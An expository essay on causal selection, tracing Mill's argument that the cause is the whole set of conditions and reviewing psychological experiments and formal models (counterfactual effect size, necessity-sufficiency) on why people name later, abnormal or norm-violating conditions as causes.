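# Causal selection: why one condition gets called "the cause", and what that means for explaining complex systems

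## Mill's argument that the cause is the whole set of conditions

Causal selection is the practice of calling one of the many conditions behind an event "the cause" and leaving the others unnamed or calling them mere "conditions". A house fire needs a spark, something dry for it to land on, air, and nobody there to put it out. Afterwards people say that the spark caused the fire, though few would claim that the spark alone could have burnt the house down.

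Discussions of causal selection usually start with a few pages from *A System of Logic*, a treatise on logic and scientific method by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873). The pages are section 3 of Book III, chapter V, *Of the Law of Universal Causation*. Mill revised the text with each edition, so quotations from chapter V follow the eighth edition (1872), the last of his lifetime, while those from chapter XII and his footnotes follow the third (1851).

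Book III is about induction, the inference from observed cases to general laws, so Mill uses the word "cause" to describe regularities. The cause of a phenomenon is whatever the phenomenon invariably follows. He declines to discuss any hidden power by which one thing brings about another.

### The dish and the total cause

A man dies after eating a particular dish, and he would not have died had he not eaten it. People would say that eating the dish caused his death. But Mill points out that eating that dish need not always be followed by death. If death invariably follows anything here, it follows the combination of eating the dish with a certain bodily constitution, a certain state of health, and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. Mill concludes, "The real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents", and says we have no right to call only one of them the cause.

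"Total cause" is a safer label for this whole set than "real cause", because Mill elsewhere uses "real cause" for something quite different. A condition is *necessary* for an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it, as fuel is for starting a petrol engine. It is *sufficient* if the effect follows once it is present. Pulling the plug is sufficient to put out a table lamp, but not necessary, since a dead bulb also does it. Eating the dish was necessary for that man's death but not sufficient. The total cause is sufficient, and each member of it is necessary given the rest. Read (1914), in *Logic*, a textbook that restates Mill's doctrine, calls it "the least antecedent that suffices". Anything that can be removed without losing the effect is not part of it. If a picture falls off the wall just after an earthquake on the other side of the world, the earthquake is not part of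 the total cause, because pictures fall without earthquakes.

In a *conjunctive* structure, the effect occurs only if all the listed factors are present. Examples are Mill's dish and a bank deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. In a *disjunctive* structure, any one of the factors is enough, as when a bus stops at the next halt if any passenger rings the bell. Mill knew that effects of one kind can have several causes, and he opens his chapter on the plurality of causes by explaining that he had earlier tied each effect to a single cause only to simplify. The total cause of a particular death is therefore one sufficient set of conditions, and other deaths have other sets. Overdetermination, as when two passengers ring at once, is an awkward case. Each ring was enough to stop the bus, so neither was necessary, and asking what would have happened without one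 of them wrongly suggests that it did nothing.

The total cause also includes things that did not happen. Read calls a condition positive if removing it would prevent the effect, and negative if introducing it would. In his example, a picture fell because it was heavy, the cord was rotten and someone slammed a door upstairs (all positive), and because nothing but the cord was holding it up (negative). Negative conditions could be listed indefinitely (nobody caught the picture, there was no shelf under it), so Mill groups them into a single condition, the absence of counteracting causes. He justifies this by arguing that a cause usually prevents some effects by the same law by which it produces others. Gravity bends the path of a cannonball with the same pull that brings down a dropped stone, so anyone who knows the law of gravity already knows what it will obstruct. He concedes in a footnote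 that a few properties look purely preventive, such as the opacity of a body that blocks light.

Read admits that the state of the world before an event, taken widely or minutely enough, never exactly recurs. A single instance can hardly establish a regularity, so he has the investigator break a complicated case into component conditions whose separate laws do recur. In practice, then, the total cause serves as a standard for judging explanations, and nobody states it in full. Mill does not require a full statement, and he allows us to leave out conditions that the listener will understand anyway or that do not matter for the purpose in hand. Read goes further and defends this habit. "Go to a good teacher" is sound advice for someone who wants to learn the fiddle, although it leaves out youth, aptitude and years of practice. He thinks that when time is short, an experienced person's sense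 of what matters most may be better than a poor attempt at the complete list.

### The condition that came last

Section 3 contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a cause is the sum of the positive and negative conditions. The second is that the condition people name as the cause is often the one that came last. The third is that people follow neither this rule nor any other consistently, so their choice is "capricious". Someone can accept the first claim in full and still think that people select conditions in an orderly way.

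Mill's examples of the habit begin with the dish, and the others follow the same pattern:

- A man's foot slips on a ladder and he falls to his death. People name the slip. They omit his weight, without which he would not have fallen.
- A man who has been taking mercury, then a common medicine, goes outdoors and catches cold. People name the exposure to the air and omit the mercury. The accurate statement costs only a few more words: exposure to the air while under the effect of mercury.
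- The crown assents to a bill. People say that the assent makes it law, and omit the votes in Parliament that had to come first. They talk this way although, as Mill remarks, no one any longer regards the assent as the principal condition.
- An assembly divides equally and the chairman's casting vote carries the measure. People name the chairman and omit everyone else who voted in favour.

The casting vote is the cleanest of these examples because the conditions are so alike. Suppose the house divides fifty to fifty. Had any one of the fifty supporters stayed at home, there would have been no tie to break and the measure would have failed. The chairman's vote contributed no more than theirs did. We single him out, Mill says, because we want to insist on his individual responsibility. (In 1851 he had written "his share of the responsibility", which sits rather better with the arithmetic.)

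Mill explains why the latest condition stands out by distinguishing events from states. An event is a change, whereas a state may have lasted for any length of time before the effect. The man at dinner had lived with his constitution for years. Eating the dish completed the set of conditions, and from that point "no other cause is waited for". The meal was the *triggering event*, and his constitution and health were *background conditions*. Because the effect begins as soon as the triggering event occurs, the two seem especially closely connected.

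Mill regards this as an illusion, and the 1851 text gives the better reason. All the conditions must *exist* immediately before the effect, but they need not all *begin* to exist then. People who call the last event the cause confuse the two. By 1872 Mill had replaced the 1851 sentence with the simpler remark that all the conditions were equally indispensable.

Mill finds that scientists, too, tend to treat the last event as the cause. They attribute a stone's fall to a force or attraction that the earth exerts, rather than to the earth itself. The earth has been there all along, but one can picture a force as spent and renewed at every instant, and so as always new. This is a shrewd observation, but Mill's only evidence is the way people phrase things. Experiments on whether people favor the last event came much later.

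Leaving out the background also distorts how large a cause seems. Read borrows the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain's distinction between an "inciting power" and the "collocation", or arrangement of circumstances, on which it acts. For example, if a demagogue makes a speech and a mob wrecks a street, anyone who thinks only of the speech will be surprised that so small a cause had so large an effect. The strength that did the damage came from the mob, which was already angry before the speech.

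### The stone, the sentinel and the missing rule

In all those examples the condition that people name came last, but Mill warns that they do not always keep to this rule or to any other. Someone throws a stone into water and it sinks to the bottom. Why? Mill first sets aside the stone, the water and the throw, since the question already mentions them. He then shows that a speaker may properly name any of the following:

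- the earth, or its attraction;
- the stone's being near enough to the earth for that attraction to prevail over the pull of other bodies;
- the stone's being heavier than an equal volume of water.

Whichever condition the speaker picks, the other two go unmentioned. All three are states that existed before the stone was thrown. The throw is the only recent event in the story, but nobody would give it as an answer.

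Mill takes the point further with the example of a sentinel. An enemy surprises an army, and people say it happened because the sentinel was off his post. They name an absence and omit the enemy and the sleeping soldiers. Mill takes them to mean that the surprise would not have happened had the sentinel been on duty. This is a *counterfactual*, a supposition about what would have happened had something been different. Mill accepts the counterfactual but denies that the absence produced anything, since nothing can come "from a mere negation". This fits a little awkwardly with his own definition of the cause, which includes negative conditions. He seems to think that the positive conditions produce the effect, and that the negative ones are the absence of anything that would prevent it.

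Mill infers from cases like these that there is no scientific ground for distinguishing the cause from the conditions. He says that people usually name the condition that is most conspicuous, or the one whose necessity they happen to be insisting on. By "capricious" he means that this choice depends on the speaker's purpose, not that it is random, and he holds that the chosen condition has no special relation to the effect.

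A critic in the *Prospective Review* of February 1850 objected that people do follow a rule, which is to call something a cause when it exerts force. On this view, whatever lured the sentinel away caused the surprise, and his absence did not. Mill replied in a long footnote to the third edition. If a bribe drew the sentinel away, its only direct effect was his absence, so the bribe can have led to the surprise only if the absence did. The force rule also picks out conditions that people don't usually call the cause. In the ladder example, the active force was the man's weight, but people name the slip. When someone stumbles while walking on a frosty day, people blame the ice or his carelessness. Hardly anyone would say that he stumbled because he walked, although walking was the only force he exerted.

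The critic's stronger objection was that when a man dies of poison, his having a body is a necessary condition, yet no one ever calls it the cause. If any condition can be chosen, this one should sometimes be chosen. Mill agrees that it never is, but answers that the condition we name is always one the hearer might need to be told about, and everybody knows that men have bodies. The choice changes when a different condition is in doubt. If Faust and Mephistopheles drank poison together, one could well say that Faust died because he was a human being with a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit.

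The reply is good, but it implies that what the hearer may not know partly constrains the choice, so "capricious" begins to look too strong. Philosophers still disagree about whether the conditions people select also differ in kind from those they pass over.

### Steps left out along a chain

Explanations omit intermediate steps as well as conditions present at the same moment as the named cause. Mill discusses these steps in chapter XII, on the explanation of laws of nature. One way to explain a law that A causes C, he writes, is to discover an intermediate link B, so that A causes B and B causes C. For example, people had always known that touching an object causes a sensation, and anatomists later found that a change in a nerve comes between the two. Similarly, strong acids blacken organic matter because some of its chemical elements first separate from the rest and combine with the acid.

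Mill now says that the change in the nerve is "the real cause" of the sensation and that the touch is only a remote cause. He used the same phrase in chapter V for the entire set of conditions, but here he uses it for the nearest known link. He adds that this ranking is provisional, since physiologists may yet find some electrical process between the touch and the nerve.

Knowing the intermediate link is useful in practice because a law with a hidden step is less dependable than the laws of the separate steps. The sequence from A to C fails if either step fails, so Mill calls it "twice as liable to failure". If A fails to produce B in 5% of cases, B independently fails to produce C in 5%, and A has no other route to C, then C follows A in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of cases. The failure rate is 9.75%, just under double. In one of Mill's examples, a man wounded in battle may not feel the wound,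 so the nerve can change without a sensation following. In another, a person who has lost a limb may feel pain in it, so a sensation can follow a nerve change that no touch produced. Anyone looking for exceptions to the rule that touch causes feeling therefore knows to look at the nerve.

An explanation can leave out both conditions that hold at the same moment and steps in a causal chain. "He died because his foot slipped" leaves out the man's weight, the height of the ladder and the hard ground, which were all present when he slipped. It also leaves out the loss of balance, the fall, the impact and the injury, which resulted from the slip.

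Most real cases involve both kinds of omission. Read calls a remote cause "doubly conditional" because it has to work through the intervening event and only partly determines that event, since new conditions join in at every step. For example, the earth's motion at one moment determines its motion at the next only in combination with its position relative to the sun, and that position changes from moment to moment. Earlier steps can also turn into lasting conditions. Mill notes that mixing sulphur, charcoal and nitre does not cause an explosion, but it produces a powder that will explode when someone lights it. The powder is a background condition if we consider only the moment of the explosion, but over a longer period it is a step between the mixing and the explosion.

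Finding out which role a factor plays usually requires an *intervention*, which sets the factor to a chosen value from outside without altering the factor's own causes. For example, a dentist's anaesthetic keeps the nerve from responding while the drill still touches the tooth, and the patient feels nothing. This shows that the pain depends on the nerve's response, but not that the response is a step between the drill and the pain, because removing a background condition would also stop the pain. Showing that it is a step requires varying the drill's touch as well and checking whether the nerve's response varies with it. A man's weight is a background condition of his fall rather than a step between the slip and the fall, because it stays the same when his foot slips.

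## Why the last event stands out

Mill used a few common phrases to show that people tend to name the condition that came last as the cause. In most of his examples, that condition also differed from the others in another way. The slip on the ladder was the last event before the fall, but it was also a mishap, unlike the climber's weight. To isolate the effect of timing, psychologists needed conditions that differed only in their order.

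### The coin game

*The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* (Byrne, Culhane and Tasso, 1995) quotes in full a case that the psychologists Miller and Gunasegaram published in 1990. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin. If the coins match, each man wins £1,000, and otherwise neither wins anything. Jones goes first and tosses heads. Cooper then tosses tails, so they win nothing. More than 80% of participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing heads than Jones tossing tails. They also expected Cooper to feel guiltier than Jones, and Jones to blame Cooper.

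Jones's heads and Cooper's tails were both necessary for the loss, since a different result from either man would have won the money. Only their order distinguishes the two tosses. People tend to give later events more causal credit than earlier ones, which is called the *recency effect*. The coin game shows a closely related tendency to imagine the later event turning out differently.

The result has held up. Nordbø (2023, *Revisiting Temporality Effect*) found it again for undoing, guilt and blame in a preregistered bachelor's thesis, although a variant that involved choice removed or even reversed it. Byrne, Segura and colleagues (2000, *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been*) replaced the coins with red and black cards, in case people were merely used to saying "heads" before "tails", and still found that people undo the second player's move. Segura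 and McCloy (2003, *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*) add that this held even when the story mentioned the second player first.

Byrne, Culhane and Tasso conclude that people treat the first event in a story as its setting, hold it fixed, and look for something to change among the events that follow. To test whether the last event stands out because it is freshest in memory, they gave 75 students a card game with an interruption. Jones draws a black card, a technical hitch stops the game, and after the restart he draws again before the other player, Brady, takes his turn. Brady's card is always the most recent, so if freshness were the explanation, people should always undo it. But when Jones's second card was red and Brady's was black, the preference for undoing Brady's card disappeared. On the researchers' account, Jones's abandoned first card is the setting, which leaves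 both later cards open to change.

The experiment counts against freshness, but the story also gives readers a winning alternative to Jones's red card, since the black card he abandoned would have matched Brady's. That alone could make his red card easier to undo mentally.

A more serious difficulty is that mentally undoing an event or blaming someone for it is not the same as calling it the cause. In *Why blame Bob?*, McCoy, Ullman and colleagues (2012) asked participants how much each player would blame the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants expected the first player to give the second a blame rating of 3.56, and the second to give the first only 2.42. The difference was no longer significant when the players sat in separate rooms and the second could not know how the first coin had landed. When participants imagined playing the game themselves, they expected to be blamed more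 if they went second, but how much they blamed the other player did not depend on who went first.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that people think *others* vaguely believe the second player, having seen the first coin, could have matched it. If so, part of the blame in the coin game comes from an illusion of control that people attribute to others.

The tendency to undo the last event is also weaker in less artificial stories. Segura and McCloy told 132 students about Maria, who does some chores, leaves the house and has a car accident. They asked which chore she might wish she had skipped. With nine chores, 26% of first answers named the last one, and no more than 10% named any other. With six chores, 18% named the last and 17% the third. With three, 29% named the last, but the difference from the other two was not significant. Segura and McCloy suggest that unrelated chores seem like a sequence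 only when there are enough of them, whereas the rules of a game make even two moves a sequence.

### How much each event changed the odds

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people consider each event in turn and credit it in proportion to how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened.

In the coin game, the chance of winning is one half before anyone tosses. It is still one half after Jones tosses heads, since Cooper's coin may land either way. It falls to zero when Cooper tosses tails. Both tosses were necessary for the loss, but only Cooper's changed the odds. On this account, people who name the last event are answering a sensible question about which event changed the odds, and they can still accept that the earlier event was necessary.

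Spellman found the predicted pattern in four experiments with college students. She also found that causal credit depends on the order in which people *learn* of events as well as the order in which the events occur. This is in slight tension with the card-game experiments, where the order of telling made no difference, but those tested what people would undo rather than what they considered causes.

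The account implies that the last event should lose its advantage when it comes too late to affect the outcome. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this in *When contributions make a difference*, using a team challenge in which players took turns. The last player received less credit or blame when the earlier players had already decided the result, but only if she knew they had. Her knowledge cannot alter how much her performance changed the odds, so judgments of responsibility must also depend on something besides probability, presumably what people think the player was trying to do.

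### Asking directly who caused it

In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) asked participants about causes and kept blame out of the basic story. Alice and Zoe work for the same company and sometimes use its central computer. Nobody knows that if both are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address. One day this happens. Participants read one version of the story and chose between Alice, Zoe, both, neither and "not sure".

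When the two women logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour before the other, many of them moved to the later woman:

| Who logged in first | Chose both | Chose the later woman |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (same time) | 81.5% | – |
| Alice | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Zoe | 36.4% | 47.7% |

This is good evidence of a recency effect in causal selection itself, because the logins were the same kind of act, the outcome was trivial, and nobody could have foreseen it. In either order, less than 18% of people gave any of the remaining answers, including the earlier woman. But the effect is moderate. About two people in five still gave the answer Mill would have approved of, and other considerations can outweigh timing. When the woman who logged in first was breaking a company rule, 62.7% named her alone.

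Mill could explain the result by saying that the first login has become a lasting state by the time the second woman logs in, so only the second login is a new event. Spellman could explain it by saying that the second login makes the email certain. Both explanations predict that the last necessary event will stand out, so telling them apart requires cases in which the events were not both necessary.

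### When either event was enough

Henne and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments with 5,507 participants and found that the preference depends on the causal structure. People favored the later event when the outcome needed both events, but the earlier one when either was enough, which is a *primacy effect*. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, describes the kind of story they used for the second case. Someone will win a bet if either of two basketball players scores a three-point basket. One scores at the start of the game and the other near the end, and people say that the early basket won the bet.

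Spellman's account can explain this reversal, but a fixed habit of naming the last event cannot. If each player has an even chance of scoring, the chance of winning the bet is 75% before the game. The early basket raises it to 100%, and the late one leaves it there.

Henne and colleagues proposed a different mechanism. They found that people more readily imagined the later event turning out differently in both structures, but how much that imagined change mattered to the outcome depended on the structure. Causal judgments depended less on the combination of order and structure when the experimenters asked people to imagine an alternative to the earlier event, and more when they asked for an alternative to the later one.

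This intervention is the strongest evidence that imagined alternatives help produce the judgments rather than just accompany them. Its result is harder to explain if people only track changes in probability, though Spellman allows that how easily people can imagine an alternative may affect how probable they think it was.

### The Counterfactual Effect Size model

We need an exact version of the idea to check that it yields both recency and primacy. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, by Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, uses the Counterfactual Effect Size model, which Quillien had developed earlier. The model describes a causal judgment as the result of three steps.

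The first step is to imagine many alternative versions of what happened. In each version, every starting event either keeps the value it actually had, with probability *s*, or gets a new value drawn from its prior probability, which is roughly how likely the event was in general. *s* is the event's *stability*. An event that actually happened therefore happens in an imagined version with probability

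*s* + (1 − *s*) × prior.

A stability of 1 means that nobody ever imagines the event going differently. The second step is to work out, from the causal structure, whether the outcome occurs in each imagined version. The third is to compute the correlation between the event and the outcome across all the versions. This correlation is the event's causal strength. With events that either happen or don't, it equals

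[P(outcome if the event happens) − P(outcome if it doesn't)] × (spread of the event ÷ spread of the outcome),

where "spread" is the standard deviation. An event thus scores highly if the outcome depends on it and if it varies enough across the imagined versions to account for much of the variation in the outcome.

The effect of timing enters only through *s*. If people more readily imagine late events going differently, late events have lower stability.

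Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two events happened, one early and one late, each with a prior of .5. The early event has a stability of .9 and the late one .2. The early event then happens in .9 + .1 × .5 = 95% of the imagined versions, and the late one in .2 + .8 × .5 = 60%. Out of 100 imagined versions, we should expect:

| | Late event happens | Late event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
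| **Early event happens** | 57 | 38 |
| **Early event doesn't happen** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the outcome requires both events. It occurs in the 57 versions at the top left and does not occur in the other 43. The late event is missing in 40 of those 43, while the early event is missing in only 5. The correlation with the outcome is about .94 for the late event and .26 for the early one, so the late event seems much more of a cause.

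Now suppose that either event is enough. The outcome fails to occur only in the 2 versions at the bottom right, where both events are missing. The late event is missing in 40 versions, but in 38 of them the early event brings about the outcome anyway. The early event is missing in only 5 versions, and the outcome fails to occur in 2 of those. The correlation with the outcome is about .17 for the late event and .62 for the early one.

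The preference has reversed even though the imagined versions are the same. If the two events had equal stabilities, the model would rate them equally in both structures. One assumption about timing is therefore enough for the model to produce both effects.

### A parcel on a conveyor belt

Quillien and colleagues tested the model on a more complicated story from Thanawala and Erb (2024). Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would stop the package because it lacks the right label. Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package arrives. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, since Clara prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. The package arrives if Anna puts it on the belt, unless Brad turns on the scanner and Clara doesn't unplug it.

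Thanawala and Erb told the story in four different orders, and the order changed whom people rated as more of a cause. Quillien and colleagues then found the stability values that best fitted these ratings. They required each position to have the same stability in all four orders, whoever performed the event, but let stability rise or fall from one position to the next. The estimates were .92 for the first event (95% interval .83–.97), .71 for the second (.62–.79) and .17 for the third (.07–.31), with no overlap between the intervals.

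These stabilities describe the causal ratings. Nobody measured what the participants imagined, so the fit shows only that such a pattern of imagining would explain the ratings. The evidence that people more readily imagine alternatives to recent events comes from other experiments, including those of Henne and colleagues.

Quillien and colleagues also tested a simpler model, based on the possibility that people just add a bonus to later events without imagining anything. It gave all three events the same stability and added a fixed amount for each later position. This model did nearly as well as the full one. Across the eight average ratings, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at .81, compared with .88 for the full model.

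Its one clear mistake came when Anna acted first, Clara second and Brad third. Clara acted after Anna, so the bonus favors Clara, but people favored Anna. The full model's explanation is that Brad acted last, so people often imagine him never turning on the scanner, and then it doesn't matter whether Clara unplugs it.

A single wrong order out of four is weak evidence. Quillien and colleagues also compared how well each model predicts ratings left out of the fitting. The full model led by 10.0 points with a standard error of 6.5, which is only about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence was stronger against the assumption that people prefer to imagine alternatives to *earlier* events. The version with that assumption predicted that Clara would get the highest rating in every order, and it trailed by 25.9 points with a standard error of 8.4.

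They did not test Spellman's account on these ratings, but it belongs in the comparison, so the table shows both accounts. The model's strengths are calculated from its median estimates. The changes in probability assume, for illustration, that each of the three people had an even chance of acting.

| Order of acts | People favored | Model's causal strength (Anna / Clara) | Rise in probability (Anna / Clara) |
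|---|---|---|---|
| Brad, Anna, Clara | Clara | .32 / .88 | .25 / .50 |
| Anna, Brad, Clara | Clara | .20 / .80 | .38 / .50 |
| Brad, Clara, Anna | Anna | .73 / .62 | .50 / .25 |
| Anna, Clara, Brad | Anna | .56 / .39 | .38 / .25 |

Both accounts favor the right person in all four orders, and Spellman's does so without any fitting. The parcel story is therefore some evidence against a plain recency bias, but little evidence that people judge causes by imagining alternatives rather than by following the odds. The experiments in which Henne and colleagues told people what to imagine give more direct evidence on that question.

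Thanawala and Erb objected to counterfactual explanations of any kind. They asked participants whether the package would have arrived if Anna had not put it on the belt. Nearly everyone correctly said no, even in the orders where they gave Anna a low causal rating. If people judged causation only by asking what would have happened without her, they should have rated Anna highly in every order.

Quillien and colleagues reply that their model takes more than that question into account. When Clara acts last, in many imagined versions Anna does her part but the package still fails to arrive because Clara leaves the scanner plugged in. This lowers the correlation between Anna's act and the outcome, even though the package never arrives without her. The reply is convincing. The finding also bears on Mill's charge of illusion, since these participants singled out one act while knowing that another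 was indispensable.

### Whether the late basket was a cause at all

Woodward accepts that people favor the early basket but denies that this is causal selection, which means choosing among factors that all made a difference. The late basket made no difference because the early one had already won the bet. People who name the early basket are therefore distinguishing a cause from a non-cause, and any theory on which causes make a difference would imply the same answer.

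Woodward contrasts ordinary causal selection with a standard philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. People don't count Billy's throw as a cause of the breakage at all. Woodward cites work on simulated collisions, unpublished when he wrote, in which people gave the object that arrived first the highest possible causal rating and the other one zero. In ordinary selection, the less favored factor gets a lower rating, but rarely zero.

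This objection is persuasive for the basketball bet. It applies equally to the two bus passengers if one rings first and the driver decides to stop before the other rings, because the second ring then has no effect.

In the numerical example above, the model gives the late event a small but nonzero strength of .17, as if it were a weak cause. If people rate the late basket at the bottom of the scale, Woodward is right and the model misses a distinction that people make. The effect of telling people what to imagine doesn't settle this, since it could come entirely from the cases where both events were needed.

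The objection does not undermine the recency effect. Both logins were necessary for the email, so choosing the later one is selection by Woodward's own definition. But the objection does weaken the claim that one mechanism explains two opposite habits of selection, because one of those habits may not be selection.

### Abrupt and gradual causes

Every candidate cause in the coin game and the login story is a brief event, but Mill's explanation relied on the contrast between events and lasting states. Many real causes fall between the two, such as a pipe leaking for years or someone slowly getting fitter.

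In *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events*, Cheung, Leone and colleagues gave 109 people short stories in which a gradual cause and an abrupt one both contributed to an outcome. In one, Barbara has been running regularly for some time and then goes on a strenuous week-long hike. Her doctor later finds that her aerobic fitness has improved. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each cause had produced the outcome.

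| Subject and outcome | Abrupt cause | Gradual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, bad | 5.45 | 4.53 |
| Finance, bad | 5.31 | 4.90 |
| Finance, good | 5.25 | 4.70 |
| Physical health, bad | 4.36 | 4.91 |
| Physical health, good | 4.21 | 6.00 |

For good environmental outcomes and for mental health, the ratings did not differ significantly.

In physical health, the abrupt cause scored lower than the gradual one, by nearly two points for good outcomes, so sudden changes don't always stand out against slow ones. The abrupt cause was also the more recent in almost all the stories, which makes these results as hard to reconcile with a general recency effect as with Mill's account. Cheung and colleagues suggest that people expect good health to come from habits such as diet and exercise. Existing beliefs about a subject can evidently outweigh both suddenness and timing.

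In the health stories, however, the preference for gradual causes was consistent when the outcome was good but varied between stories when it was bad. One of the bad outcomes was a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, with Covid-19 as the abrupt cause, and participants may not have known that the infection can contribute to diabetes. The experiment is also an imperfect test of Mill's view, because regular running is a long series of events rather than a state.

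In the first study, the abrupt cause usually came later, so its lead in the other subjects could have been due to suddenness or recency. In a pilot study with 164 people, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the finance stories so that the abrupt cause came either before or after the gradual one. The order changed the pattern of ratings (p = .015), and the more recent cause tended to score higher. But neither preference was statistically significant on its own (p = .061 when the abrupt cause came later, p = .140 when it came earlier). This suggests that recency matters more than suddenness, at least in financial stories, but a larger study could easily overturn that conclusion.

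The pilot also asked people what could have gone differently. They mentioned the abrupt cause more often in both orders, even when their causal ratings leaned towards the gradual one. This is a problem for the view that people's causal judgments follow the alternatives that come to mind most easily. Cheung and colleagues think one large loss may be easier to imagine not happening than many small ones, whichever did more damage.

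## Why unusual and rule-breaking conditions are preferred

In the login story, a broken company rule outweighed the preference for calling the later woman the cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when ordinary people and courts choose a cause, they look for deliberate human acts and for *abnormal* conditions, meaning ones that depart from the usual or proper course of events. Every fire needs oxygen, and normally nobody mentions it. But if a fire breaks out in a factory that keeps oxygen away from a delicate process, people readily say that the oxygen caused it, because oxygen is abnormal there, even though the chemistry is the same as in an ordinary fire.

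Several of Mill's examples fit this idea. A slip on a ladder is unusual, while the climber's weight is not. The sentinel had a duty to be at his post, while the other soldiers were allowed to sleep. So the choice that Mill called capricious may follow a rule. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes how Hart and Honoré's book led psychologists to treat people as "intuitive lawyers", who judge causes in order to settle responsibility. This leaves open whether abnormality affects what people think caused an event or only whom they want to hold responsible for it.

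### Pens and plants

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Knobe and Fraser separated the two meanings in a 2008 story, which Reuter and colleagues reprint. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

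Participants agreed significantly more that Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had. Frequency does not explain this, because professors in the story typically take pens too. Smith differs from the assistant only in having broken a rule.

Norms also affect which omissions count as causes. Woodward discusses an example from Bebb and Beebee (2024) in which Jack, a gardener, fails to water the plants in his care and they die. The plants would also have survived if the Queen had watered them, yet people say that Jack's failure, not the Queen's, killed them.

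In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) use the term "problem of isomorphism" for the difficulty that two factors can be related to an outcome by the same counterfactuals and still get different causal judgments. In their example, a homeowner goes on vacation in hot, dry weather, the neighbor doesn't water her flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers count the weather as a cause but not the neighbor's inaction, and others disagree. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add to the causal model a *normality ordering*, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal. Two people can then agree about what would have happened in each situation and still disagree about the cause, because they rank the situations differently.

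The drawback of this flexibility is that anyone who can choose the ordering after hearing the verdict can explain any verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock present their theory as a framework and leave it to others to find out what determines the ordering. *Absence and Abnormality* adds to frequency and morality two more candidates for what determines it. These are norms of proper functioning, as when an alarm clock fails to go off and makes someone late, and local customs, as when a man shocks a synagogue by not wearing a yarmulke.

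*Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) points out that a rule about who waters the plants should matter little to a judgment about causes if people are looking for dependencies that carry over to new circumstances. The rule should matter much more if they are looking for a condition to change.

### The necessity-sufficiency measure

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a formula for the effect of normality. Call the candidate cause C, the other factor A and the effect E. Pr(C) is the probability that people imagine C happening when they think about how things might have gone. In a game of chance, this could simply be how often C happens. For an act that breaks a rule, it is lower than the act's frequency, because people tend to imagine others behaving as they should. The causal strength of C is then

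[1 − Pr(C)] × necessity + Pr(C) × sufficiency.

The *necessity* of C is 1 if E would not have happened had an intervention removed C from the actual situation, and 0 if E would have happened anyway. The *sufficiency* of C is the proportion of situations with neither C nor E in which E would follow if an intervention added C.

The weights make sense if we picture someone imagining alternatives. When they imagine C not happening, they can check whether C is necessary for E, and when they imagine it happening, they can check whether it is sufficient. People mostly imagine a rare event not happening, so its score depends mainly on its necessity. The Counterfactual Effect Size model instead measures how closely C and E are correlated across all the alternatives.

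Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and dry leaves, and both are present. Each was necessary, so necessity is 1. Adding one of them to a situation without it starts a fire only if the other is there, so the sufficiency of C is Pr(A). The formula becomes

1 − Pr(C) + Pr(A)Pr(C).

If lit matches are present 10% of the time and dry leaves 90%, the match scores 1 − .1 + .9 × .1 = .99. The leaves score 1 − .9 + .1 × .9 = .19. The rarer condition gets far more credit, an effect known as *abnormal inflation*. (Woodward writes at one point that the value rises as C becomes more common. But the formula is the same as 1 − Pr(C)[1 − Pr(A)], which falls as Pr(C) rises unless A is certain.)

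In a disjunctive structure the preference reverses. Suppose the lights in a shared office come on if anyone is in. One colleague comes in on 90% of days and another on 10%, and today both are there. If either one were absent, the lights would still be on, so the necessity of each is 0. Either one alone is enough, so the sufficiency of each is 1. The formula reduces to Pr(C), which is .9 for the regular colleague and .1 for the rare visitor. Icard and colleagues call this preference for the normal cause *abnormal deflation*. They predicted it from the formula and then found it in two studies.

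The conjunctive formula also implies that one factor's score depends on how normal the other one is:

| Strength of C when E needs both factors | A is usual (.9) | A is unusual (.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **C is usual (.9)** | .91 | .19 |
| **C is unusual (.1)** | .99 | .91 |

In the top row, the strength of an ordinary factor falls from .91 to .19 when the other factor becomes unusual, an effect called *causal supersession*. In the pen story, this means the assistant should seem less of a cause because the professor broke a rule, even though the assistant did nothing different.

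The columns show an interaction. Making C unusual raises its strength by .08 if A is usual, but by .72 if A is unusual too. Knobe and Icard tested this prediction with 1,008 participants and found that breaking a norm increased an agent's causal rating more when the other agent was also breaking one. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found the same interaction for moral norms, with 1,000 participants, and for norms of proper functioning, with 3,000. A simple preference for whatever is unusual would not produce this pattern, so the interaction is better evidence for the formula than abnormal inflation alone.

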